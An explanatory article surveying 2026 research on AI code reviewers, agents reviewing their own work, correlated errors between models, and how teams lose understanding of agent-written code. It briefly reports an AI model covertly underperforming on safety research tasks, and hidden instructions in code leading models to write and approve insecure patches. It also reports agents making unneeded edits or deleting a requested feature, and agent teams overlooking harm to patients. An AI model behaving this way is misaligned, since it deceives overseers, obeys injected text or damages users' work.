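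Other tests, mostly with older models, have given lower detection rates, though these results are now mainly of historical interest. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha et al., 2026) tested nine review systems on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a bug into an open-source Python project. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs. Having the agent criticise and revise its own review helped with all four models tested. Sashiko, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 53.6% of the bugs corrected by a sample of 1,000 later fixes to the Linux kernel.

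Sashiko's result shows that an AI reviewer can add something to human review, but not that it is better at reviewing than people are. According to Sashiko's documentation, the result is in some sense already above the human level, because human reviewers had let all the bugs in the sample through. But the sample included only bugs that people had missed, so people score zero on it by definition.

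### False alarms

A reviewer could find every bug by objecting to every line, so a detection rate means little without a count of false alarms. Yang and colleagues didn't count them. Opus 5 reported about six findings per change, at most one of which could match the known bug. Some of the others may have been real bugs that nobody had recorded.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured both kinds of error with newer models. The study comes from Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that runs an AI review before every push. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 reviewed 90 agent-written patches for Django, a Python framework for building websites. All the patches passed the SWE-bench Verified benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check. The models could run code and had to accept or reject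 each patch.

At its highest tested effort setting, Opus accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches (45%) and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones (6%). No other model or setting accepted fewer wrong patches. At medium effort, Haiku accepted 35 wrong patches (64%) and rejected 7 correct ones (20%).

Suppose agents submit 1,000 patches that pass their tests and 167 are wrong, the share Shen and colleagues calculated for Django. At its error rates, Opus would accept 76 of the wrong patches and reject the other 91, along with 48 of the 833 correct ones. The share of accepted patches that are correct would rise from 83% to 91%, but about a third of the rejected patches would be correct. A team could catch those mistakes by reading every rejected patch, but no one would examine the 76 wrong patches that Opus accepted.

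The 45% may be too high, because the stricter tests were based on the official fixes and sometimes demanded more than the issue asked for. Of the 55 wrong patches, a model judged that only 6 failed a test of something the issue clearly required, while 32 failed a test of something it didn't require. So some of the apparent mistakes may have been reasonable decisions to accept a patch.

Given only the text of an issue, Opus also reproduced from memory every new line of the official fix for 38 of 67 issues. This didn't seem to help it review. When its memory of the fix was decisive, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise. Perhaps it compared the patch with the fix it remembered and overlooked small differences, but these patches may also have been harder to judge.

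False alarms depend heavily on what the reviewer is asked to do. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave agents five correct pull requests and told them to review and fix each one. Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64% of runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 80% of runs and deleted the feature in the other 20%. An instruction to fix code implies that something is wrong with it, and leaving it alone can look like failing at the task. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, had told their reviewers to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a bug that mattered.

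### What companies measure

Companies have used AI reviewers on a large scale, but their published figures mostly describe how developers responded to comments. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's own results for its review product as of March 2026. After Anthropic introduced the product, the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Reviews reported problems in 84% of changes with more than 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 per change, and in 31% of changes with fewer than 50 lines. Engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect.

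The rise to 54% shows that more changes received comments, but we don't know how many bugs those comments prevented or how many the reviewer missed. The figure of less than 1% counts only findings that an engineer marked as wrong, and many developers don't respond at all. *HalluJudge* (2026) used comments from Atlassian's AI reviewer, which posts more than 40,000 a month. Developers gave feedback on 557 of the 2,000 comments collected over three months.

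Other companies report the share of review comments that developers resolved. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) gives a rate of about 40% for AutoCommenter, a Google system that checks code against the company's written best practices. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a rate of 73.8% at Beko, a household appliance maker, but points out that closing a comment thread doesn't prove that anyone fixed the problem. The rates therefore can't be used to rank the systems, especially since AutoCommenter checks a narrower set of things.

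A reviewer whose comments are all useful may still miss most of the bugs. Pereira and colleagues also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial Google product. Their judges considered 78.0% of its comments useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A company that looked only at developers' reactions could conclude that such a reviewer works well.

The difference in price also makes it hard to apply the benchmark results to commercial products. Anthropic says that a review by its service costs $15 to $25 on average and takes about 20 minutes. A review cost about $3 in Yang's test with Opus 5 and 12 cents in Shen's with Opus 5.5 at high effort. A more expensive service may find more defects, but Anthropic's announcement and documentation don't give a detection rate.

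### Which kinds of defect AI reviewers find

AI reviewers do best on bugs that are visible in the diff. In Yang's data, their odds of finding one were 2.6 times their odds of finding a bug that required reading other files, knowing the project or running the code. The odds were 1.9 times as high for severe bugs as for less severe ones. Compared with human reviewers, the AI reviewers did relatively better on severe bugs and on reliability problems, such as crashes.

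AI reviewers' advantage on severe bugs may come partly from how the test's bugs were chosen. Half of them came from reports made after the merge, and people are more likely to report a bug that crashes the program than one that misaligns a button. This makes human reviewers appear to miss severe bugs more often than they do. But Opus 5 found nearly two thirds of the bugs that had got past review, so it can find faults that people overlook.

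Human reviewers did relatively better on bugs that affected maintainability. Their advantage may be larger than the test showed, because it excluded most human comments about structure and readability. Agents were also less likely to find usability bugs than functional bugs. Some of this comes from the agents' instructions, because review products concentrate on serious bugs. A team can ask them to pay more attention to usability or structure.

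AI reviewers do worst when the code looks reasonable and only outside knowledge shows that it is wrong. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of several small functions. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending largely on how much specialised knowledge the bug required. One function used the wrong method to calculate interest rates between known values. In all five runs, the AI reviewer flagged the order of the data but marked the calculation as correct. The experiments were tiny and used models from early 2026 or before, so the exact percentages are less informative than the overall pattern.

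Yang and colleagues describe a similar failure in Selenium, a tool for testing websites. A code comment and the pull request description both explained what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model accepted it. The risk is greater with agents' pull requests because the agent usually writes the description as well as the code. If Ana's agent writes that the new rule applies "everywhere", an AI reviewer may not check the invoice.

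Bugs that depend on distant code are harder for AI reviewers, but people aren't necessarily better at finding them. Human reviewers of Chromium OS also missed more security flaws when a change touched more directories. An AI reviewer can search a large codebase in minutes, while Ben may find the invoice fault only because he remembers it. None of these studies tested people and AI reviewers on the same bugs of this kind under the same conditions.

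There is also no such comparison for race conditions, faulty access control or the other kinds of security flaw that Chromium OS reviewers often missed. The benchmarks don't measure whether a reviewer can recognize an unnecessary change. An AI reviewer might find the double refund in the order-history change Ana's agent made, but it would get no credit in any of these tests for asking why the team was improving a system it was about to replace.

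## Can an agent review its own work?

According to Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, most AI reviews of agents' pull requests come from the same product that wrote the code. For Copilot's agent, the share is about 96%. A model can catch many of its own faults this way, especially in a fresh session that runs the code. But it tends to miss the same things in review that it missed while writing, and extra copies of one model help less than one would expect from their number.

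### Three forms of self-review

Suppose Ana's agent has corrected the delivery rule in the basket but left the invoice unchanged. She can have the same model check the work in three ways.

| Form | What happens | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | The agent rereads its diff in the conversation where it wrote it | Nothing, though the agent does look again | Its earlier reasoning, its reading of the task and its training |
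| Fresh session | A new conversation receives the diff, and perhaps the request | The earlier reasoning | The training, and any ambiguity in the request |
| Several copies voting | Several new conversations judge the same diff, and the majority decides | The earlier reasoning, and some of the luck of a single run | The training, and any ambiguity in the request |

A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so taking the majority answer across several runs can correct an occasional mistake, but not one that most runs make.

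### Rereading in the same session

People often defend work they have just finished, and language models show a similar bias. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real GitHub issues and rate how likely the patches were to be correct. The models rated them either in the same conversation or in a new one, where the patch appeared in the user's message.

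The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. With a single reply, a wrong patch outscored a correct one in about one of nine pairs, compared with one in a hundred in a new conversation. The bias raised the ratings of wrong patches the most. In another test, instructions hidden in the code led models to write insecure patches, and the bias made them up to five times as likely to approve those patches.

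A model's ratings of a patch depended on whether the patch appeared in the model's own part of the conversation. Telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the patch hardly changed its ratings. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, so the practical remedy is to review the patch in a new session, which takes little effort.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found a much smaller benefit from reviewing in a fresh session. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced 30 texts in Korean (ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Song scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were right. Reviews scored 27.1% in the original session and 28.6% in a fresh one, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference may be small because the errors were planted afterwards, in separate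 sessions, so the original conversation contained no reasoning in their favour. Asking for a second pass lowered the score to 21.7%, significantly below that of a fresh session.

### What a fresh session misses

A model can still approve its own mistakes when it reviews them in a fresh session. In *Articulate but Wrong*, Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) asked 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, to convert short programs from Python 2 to Python 3. Dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3, so an unchanged line can produce a different result. In a separate call, each model then judged whether its converted program still behaved like the original, without knowing that the program was its own.

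In the group of programs designed around such traps, 262 conversions changed the program's behaviour. The models recognised 179 of these (68%) and approved the other 83. One model approved all of its faulty conversions. Several approved none of theirs, but a model that objected to every conversion would also approve none. In some of the wrong approvals, the model correctly described the difference between the two Python versions but still concluded that the result would be the same.

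Newer models have the same difficulty with harder code. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, to accept or reject finished implementations without knowing who had written them. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

Reviewers do far better on some other tests. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a study in which 12 current models reviewed small hardware designs in matched pairs, one correct and one faulty. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Much of the contrast is probably due to the kind of fault. In Cuadron and Gupta's material, an agent had already considered the work finished and its own tests had passed, so the obvious faults were gone.

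### One misreading in both code and tests

Tests written by the agent are a weak check on its understanding of the task. Sion and April (2026) explain in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that an agent writes both the program and the tests from the same interpretation of the specification, then revises them until they agree. If the specification offers free delivery "from 50 euros" and the agent takes this to mean "above 50 euros", the program will charge for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros, and the tests will expect that charge.

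A fresh session that starts by reading the code and its tests can adopt the same misreading of the specification that produced them. Sion and April therefore had the reviewing session write its own tests from the specification before it saw the code.

Several studies from 2026 found agents whose tests passed even though their code was faulty. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system that alternates between writing tests and writing code. In most of its failures, the code passed the system's own tests but failed the project's. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) reports that in 75.3% of failed runs, the agent either left out a relevant check of what the user would do or tested something else in its place. In one example, a test of an internal routine passed, but the live service still behaved as it had before.

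The agents in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) wrote their own version of make, a tool that builds other programs. It passed all the agents' tests, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Trying it on real software exposed missing features, which took about another week to implement and debug.

An agent can also understand a requirement but overlook part of it when writing tests. This was the only problem Sion and April observed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a correct program in all 15 of their runs, but its tests left some behaviour unchecked, so a later change could have broken that behaviour without any test failing.

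### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of defects. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they tend to miss the same defects, the share is higher:

share missed by both = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

p is the share of defects each reviewer misses, and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (their misses are independent) to 1 (they miss exactly the same defects). With p = 0.3, the formula gives 0.09 + 0.21 × r.

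| Correlation | Missed by both | Share of one reviewer's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, a second review catches only half as many of the remaining defects as an independent one would.

Song's counts allow a rough estimate of how strongly the misses of two models from different developers correlate. In one run, a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of the 150 planted errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and both missed the same 65. Independent reviewers with the same success rates would have had about 54 misses in common. The correlation between the models' misses is about 0.31. Some of it must come from errors that are hard for any reader to see, so a human reviewer's misses would probably correlate with a model's too.

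People who work separately also make the same mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program from the same missile-defence specification without communicating. They ran the programs on a million random inputs and found that several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Most of the shared failures came from a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometric calculations.

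Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs written by agents with many models and three programming languages. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them. Programs from different tools and in different languages shared this fault, so a difficult or ambiguous specification can be enough to make two authors make the same mistake, even without identical training.

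Errors can also be specific to one model. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) replayed real changes from a production codebase. On one of them, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in all four of its runs, each at a different effort setting. On another change, no model from any company passed.

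### What voting can and can't fix

Ron and colleagues also let groups of three programs vote on each answer. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But the worst single program failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting a few very bad programs. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because at least two of the three programs shared the fault.

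*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared voting among programs written by one model with voting among programs written by different models. It tested 12 models, mostly small or older ones, on 224 contest problems. When five programs voted, the share of problems solved completely rose from 88% to 91%. Groups from a single model achieved only 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 44% for groups that mixed models. No pair of models did better than the strongest model alone.

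These programs voted on answers, whereas reviewers vote on whether something is a defect. A majority rule also discards real defects that only one reviewer noticed. If three independent reviewers each miss 30% of defects and at least two must notice a defect before anyone acts on it, the group misses 21.6%. Acting on every finding from just two of them would miss 9%. Voting is better at removing false alarms. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of raising a particular false alarm, the chance that at least two of three do so is about 10%.

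Voting changes neither figure when the copies are perfectly correlated. A team that wants to find more defects should therefore check every finding from every copy, and use votes only to reduce noise.

### The case for letting agents check themselves

Self-review is strongest when it produces test results as well as an opinion. An agent's own account of its work may not be enough. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on some safety research tasks.

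*How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends three kinds of test that are harder to pass by accident. Each could have exposed the fault in Ana's shop.

- **End-to-end tests** follow a whole task as a user would do it. A test could place an order of exactly 50 euros and compare the checkout page with the invoice.
- **Property tests** state a rule that must always hold and try to break it with thousands of generated inputs. Here the rule could be that the basket and the invoice always show the same total.
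- **Differential tests** run the old and new versions on the same inputs and report every difference. The new delivery rule should change orders of exactly 50 euros and no others.

The agent still has to choose the right journey, rule or comparison. A property test of the misread rule "delivery costs money at 50 euros or less" would pass thousands of times without revealing the mistake. But a rule such as "the two totals agree" doesn't depend on the free-delivery limit, so testing it can reveal a fault even if the agent has misunderstood the limit.

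Sion and April provide the best controlled evidence that a fresh session of the same model adds something. They planted 46 faults in three small services, then ran tests from the original Sonnet 5.5 session and from a fresh session. The original tests caught 85.1% of the faults, and the fresh session's caught 95.4%. Two of the faults tied data to a login session instead of to the user. The original tests never caught these, while the fresh session's tests did in six of ten attempts.

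Some of the gain may come from extra effort, because the fresh session used about 126,000 more tokens and received deliberately altered versions of the program to help strengthen its tests. Tests written from the specification alone, without that help, caught 90.6%. The two sets of tests also did equally well on 34 of the 46 faults.

False alarms remained a problem because a single wrong test can block a release, even though fewer than 1% of the fresh session's tests were wrong. After Sion and April corrected an error in their test software, the fresh session's tests would still have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. The session that wrote the program could often explain why an objection was mistaken, which gives a person something specific to decide.

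Evidence also comes from the Claude Code team, where Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the code, according to Osmani. paddo cites the team's figures for June to September 2026, when it merged more than twice as many pull requests as before and its revert rate fell by more than 40%. These results are encouraging, but the team also requires human approval for risky changes, runs security checks and releases in stages, so the figures can't show how much self-review contributed.

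Cuadron and Gupta tested whether agents do better when they learn that their work has failed. Ten agents worked through sequences of 20 requests, with each request handled in a fresh session on the code left by the previous one. On average, they completed 51% of the sequences. The figure rose to 59% when agents were notified of each failed verification, without further details, and allowed one repair attempt. Agents can therefore repair some faults that they don't notice unaided. The notifications relied on hidden tests, though, which a team has only if someone writes them.

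### A second model from another developer

Models with different training should have different blind spots, but Song's results don't clearly show that pairing them improves review. In the main result, one review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 4.1 percentage points less than the mixed pair, a difference that was not significant, so the gain over Opus may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

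The scoring may also have favoured the mixed pair. A program matched findings to errors partly by Korean keywords, and in the run used for the main comparison, 20 of the 30 Opus reviews were in English. On the code modules alone, a fresh session of Opus had the highest F1 score, 40.7% compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better overall than Opus reviewing its own work.

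In Sion and April's study, replacing the fresh Sonnet 5.5 session with GPT-5.5 made the result worse. GPT-5.5's tests caught 85.1% of the planted faults, no more than the original session's own tests. Because the study used only one pair of models, it can't separate the effect of using another developer's model from that of using a weaker tester.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that results depended on which model did the reviewing. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed and revised GPT-5.5's solutions to programming problems, it fixed 26 failing solutions and broke five that had worked. With the roles reversed, GPT-5.5 fixed three and broke 13. Opus's reviews of its own solutions were ineffective. Because these reviewers could change the code, their bad judgments damaged it directly, which can't happen when a reviewer only comments.

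Models from different developers may also become less useful as checks on one another as they become more accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlated more strongly between models from the same developer, which favours using another company's model as the reviewer, but errors also correlated more strongly between more accurate models.

paddo's log is the most favourable evidence for a second developer's model, and also the weakest. From 20 September to 27 October 2026, it records 51 cases in which Codex, Grok or Gemini reviewed a change after Claude had done so. In 29 of them, the second model found a serious bug that Claude then confirmed, such as a refund counted twice. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

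The log's author lists several flaws. Some commits landed between the two reviews, so a few bugs may have been new. Twelve of the 29 serious cases came from one large pull request. Claude had run at medium effort, and a small model had extracted the counts. There was also no comparison with a second Claude review, which might have found some of the same bugs.

*Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a controlled pilot with only 20 pairs of coding tasks. The pilot measured what reviewers found, not whether the software improved. It also showed that a cancelled review could still count as complete, so a team that adds another company's model as a reviewer has to check that the model received the whole change and returned a usable answer.

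On this evidence, a team should choose a second model mainly for how well it finds bugs in the team's own code. If two models review equally well, the team has reason to prefer the one from another developer, but that difference doesn't make up for weak reviewing.

### When agents share responsibility

Large tasks often go to a team of agents, and each agent may leave the checking to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the agents to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping costs below a limit that made this impossible, so they had to choose between patient safety and lower costs.

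With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the models tested, at 3 points. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave on another.

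Teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete system, to discover that it did harm, and to try to fix the harm once they had seen it. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage. Another model labelled the behaviours from the transcripts and had access to each run's result, which may have influenced its labels.

Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Similarly, if one agent in Ana's shop changed the basket and another handled the invoice, each with its own reviewer, every part could pass review without anyone placing a complete order.

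In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work, and one agent was responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any file. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models on tasks with a built-in conflict of goals, so the remedy may work less well for ordinary bugs. But it gives one agent the job of running the finished product, which none of the agents reviewing separate parts had.

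## What does a team learn from review, and what teaches it when no one reads the code?

Ben caught the fault in Ana's delivery rule because he knew the invoicing code, which he may have learned by reviewing other people's changes. Through review, people see far more code than they write, but it is hard to measure how much of it they learn. Experiments from 2026 show that developers understand code less well when an AI wrote it for them, though the effect depends heavily on how they worked with the AI.

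### Files a developer has seen

Rigby and Bird (2013) measured how many files review adds to those a developer knows about, in three Microsoft projects (Bing, Office and SQL Server) and two led by Google (Android and Chromium OS). They counted a developer as knowing about a file after submitting a change to it or reviewing someone else's. The median Chromium OS developer had changed 24 files and reviewed changes to 38. Many files were in both groups, so the total was 43, or 79% more than the developer had changed. The increase was 66% for Android, 100% for Bing, 122% for Office and 150% for SQL Server.

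This definition of knowledge is generous. Ben counts as knowing about the whole invoicing file after reviewing a one-line change to it, and at Microsoft a review counted even if the reviewer signed off without commenting. The figures therefore show how much code people had a chance to learn about. They also depend on the assumption that authors know the files they change, which was reasonable in 2013 but isn't if an agent made the change.

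### Reviewers as hidden owners

Teams often work out who knows a piece of code by looking at who wrote it. In 2016, Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, in *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, showed how many people this overlooks. For each module (a directory of code), they calculated two shares for every developer over the six months before a release:

- authorship share = changes the developer wrote ÷ all changes to the module
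- review share = the developer's part in reviewing changes ÷ all changes to the module

Suppose the invoicing code had 100 changes, of which Ben wrote two and reviewed 30, each time with one other reviewer. His authorship share is 2%. If he gets half the credit for each review, his review share is 15%. The researchers set the threshold for a major contributor at 5%, so Ben is a minor author but a major reviewer.

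Across six releases of Qt and the cloud platform OpenStack, 67% to 86% of the people who contributed to a module wrote none of its changes but helped review 21% to 39% of them. Of the developers who looked like minor contributors based on authorship alone, 13% to 58% were major contributors when their reviewing was also counted.

The researchers also found that modules with a larger proportion of people who had both written and reviewed little were more likely to have defects after release, even after allowing for the module's size and how much it had changed. This doesn't prove that reviewing prevented defects by spreading knowledge, because a module that many people touch briefly may have to serve many purposes, which could itself cause defects. Every change in the modules studied had also gone through review, so the data can't show what happens without it.

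If an agent writes most of the invoicing code and nobody reviews it, no one on the team will pass 5% on either measure. Everyone who touches the code will then be in the group that Thongtanunam and colleagues linked to defects. We don't know whether that link holds for code that agents write, but the team would have no obvious person to ask about invoices.

### Do authors get better?

If reviewers' comments teach developers, their work should improve as they receive more comments. Caulo and colleagues tested this in 2020 on 32,062 reviewed pull requests by 728 developers who had joined GitHub in 2015. They checked whether projects accepted developers' later pull requests more often and whether reviewers' comments became more positive. They couldn't detect an improvement, and said their choice of measures might be the reason. For example, people tend to attempt harder changes as they gain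 experience, so a developer who had learned a lot could still have the same acceptance rate.

Dorner and colleagues simulated how information could spread through code review at Microsoft, Spotify and the travel company Trivago. They treated each review as a conversation in which any participant could pass information to the others. At the two smaller companies, information from an average participant could reach 72% to 85% of all participants within four weeks. These figures are upper limits because the simulation assumes that people pass on everything they hear. It shows that review connects enough people to spread knowledge widely, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge actually spreads.

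So the evidence for learning is weaker than the evidence for exposure. But Caulo's negative result is poor evidence that review teaches nothing, because it is about the code author's general skill. Such data wouldn't capture Ben's knowledge of a particular file.

### A missing learner and a missing reader

Agents can reduce what a team learns in two ways. When an agent writes the change, no colleague has to act on the reviewer's comments. When nobody reviews the change, no second person gets to know the code.

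| Who writes the change | Who reviews it | Who can learn from comments | Who knows the code afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | Ana | Ana and Ben |
| Ana's agent | Ben | Ana, if she reads them | Ben, and Ana as far as she has read the code |
| Ana | Nobody | Nobody | Ana |
| Ana's agent | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, unless Ana has read the code |

Suppose Ben comments that the delivery rule exists in two places. If Ana wrote the change herself, she has to find and correct the second copy, and she will probably remember it next time. If she forwards the comment to her agent, the agent corrects the invoice and she may remember nothing. The agent's next session won't have this information either, unless it searches for the second copy or someone has added a note to the guidance file. Junior developers probably have the most to lose from this. Some practitioners whose writing Agarwal and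 colleagues analysed describe review exchanges as the way senior engineers pass on their judgment.

Ben still learns about the code in this case. If no person reviews the change, the team loses that too, even if an AI reviews it. Even when people write the code, they learn little from AI reviewers beyond the fault at hand, because nearly all the AI comments point out defects or suggest improvements.

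The two losses need different remedies. Ana can keep learning from Ben's comments if she makes some of the corrections herself. A second person has to study the code to know it, but can do so after the merge. A reviewer looking for defects should read the change before customers use it, while someone who only wants to understand it can read it a week later.

### Comprehension debt

Comprehension debt is the gap between the code a team runs and the code its members understand. The name builds on Ward Cunningham's 1992 comparison of shipping immature code to borrowing money. The team moves faster at first but has extra work later. Some researchers call it cognitive debt, and their definitions differ. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) defines it for one person and a specific task, while *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent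 Debt* (2026) treats it as a property of a team. If Ben understands the invoicing code and Ana doesn't, Ana has a debt whenever she needs to change that code, but the team has one only when Ben is away.

Teams sometimes choose to put off understanding their code. Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described doing this as long as the code worked. When a bug appeared that nobody could follow, some handed it back to the agent and relied on tests to check the fix. Students who worked with AI tools reported something similar in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026), which draws on 621 diaries from 207 students. One student's code worked well at first, but when it needed changing, the student couldn't understand even its simplest syntax.

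The amount of code an agent writes is a poor measure of comprehension debt. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out that someone can delegate a lot and still understand the result, while a single critical component that nobody understands can create a large debt. AI isn't the only cause, and one article analysed in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) calls the debt a bad engineering practice that AI amplifies.

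Review doesn't always prevent this debt either. Agarwal and colleagues theorize that when reviewers concentrate on a change's purpose and overall structure, the debt grows even if they review thoroughly, because nobody forms a picture of the details. That may already be common, since most respondents in LeadDev's November survey said they don't understand every detail of the code they review.

There is still no established way to measure a whole team's debt. A team could estimate it roughly by reversing Rigby and Bird's count and listing the files that no current member has written or reviewed. This would underestimate the debt, because approving a file without reading it would take it off the list. The team would also have to count files that an agent changed through Ana's account as unread unless she had studied them.

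### How well people know code that an AI wrote for them

Oertel and colleagues offer one of the few direct measurements for individuals. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each person wrote one small Java program alone and another with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted faults in all three programs and asked the participants to find them without tools.

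| Program | Faults found | Average time spent searching |
|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People also marked correct code as faulty more often in the program they hadn't seen, where 12.7% of their markings were wrong, compared with 2.4% in their own code and 3.4% in the code they had written with AI.

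Participants took an average of 14 minutes 31 seconds to write a program with AI and 24 minutes 41 seconds without it. The assistant therefore saved about ten minutes of writing, but it added 30 seconds of searching for faults and led participants to miss some. The time saved outweighs the harm for programs this small, but each was only a single method, and participants searched for the faults in the same session. The harm could be much greater in a large system that someone comes back to after a year.

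If a team merges an agent's code without reading it, whoever repairs it later starts in roughly the same position as the participants in the last row. But nobody in the experiment had reviewed another person's program before searching it, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 66.9% and 88.5% an ordinary review would close.

The participants also used a small model, Qwen3-32B, and had to fit its answers into their program themselves. Someone who launches an agent may do much less of that work. Participants who took more of their program from the assistant, or pasted more of the task description into their prompts, needed longer to find faults. But participants chose how to work, so those with less interest in the task may have both relied more on the assistant and taken longer to find faults.

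*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared a coding agent with a chatbot. In the study, 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a website. Half used an agent running GPT-4.1 that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only general code snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. Everyone then answered up to 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed.

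The agent's users finished the website faster and more accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. When they then had to add features without the agent, they did slightly better than the chatbot group, but only because they started with better code. They did worse once the researchers adjusted for that.

Reading the agent's edits may have helped. The six users who accepted edits by sending another prompt answered an average of 62% of the questions correctly, while the seven who accepted edits file by file averaged 78%, still below the chatbot group's average. The file-by-file group also knew more about web programming beforehand, so the difference can't all be attributed to reading.

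### Skills that carry over to other code

A developer also needs general skills to judge code, whoever wrote it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised experiment from Anthropic's fellows programme, tested how AI affects learning these skills. Fifty-two developers worked on two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio before. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which saw their code and could produce complete solutions. Participants had 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI on concepts, reading code and debugging.

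Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that the group with AI scored an average of 50% and the group without AI 67%. The 17% difference given in the study is therefore in percentage points, and the AI group's score was about a quarter lower in relative terms. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest for debugging, probably because the people without AI had run into more errors and had to solve them.

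Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% |
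| Had it find errors or check the code repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

Weighted by group size, the top three groups averaged 69% and the bottom three 33%. So the 12 people who used the assistant to understand the library did about as well as those without AI, and the overall loss came from the other 12. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have been more curious or more able. The 86% also comes from only two people. The result suggests a promising way to work, but doesn't show that telling everyone to ask questions would raise their scores to that level.

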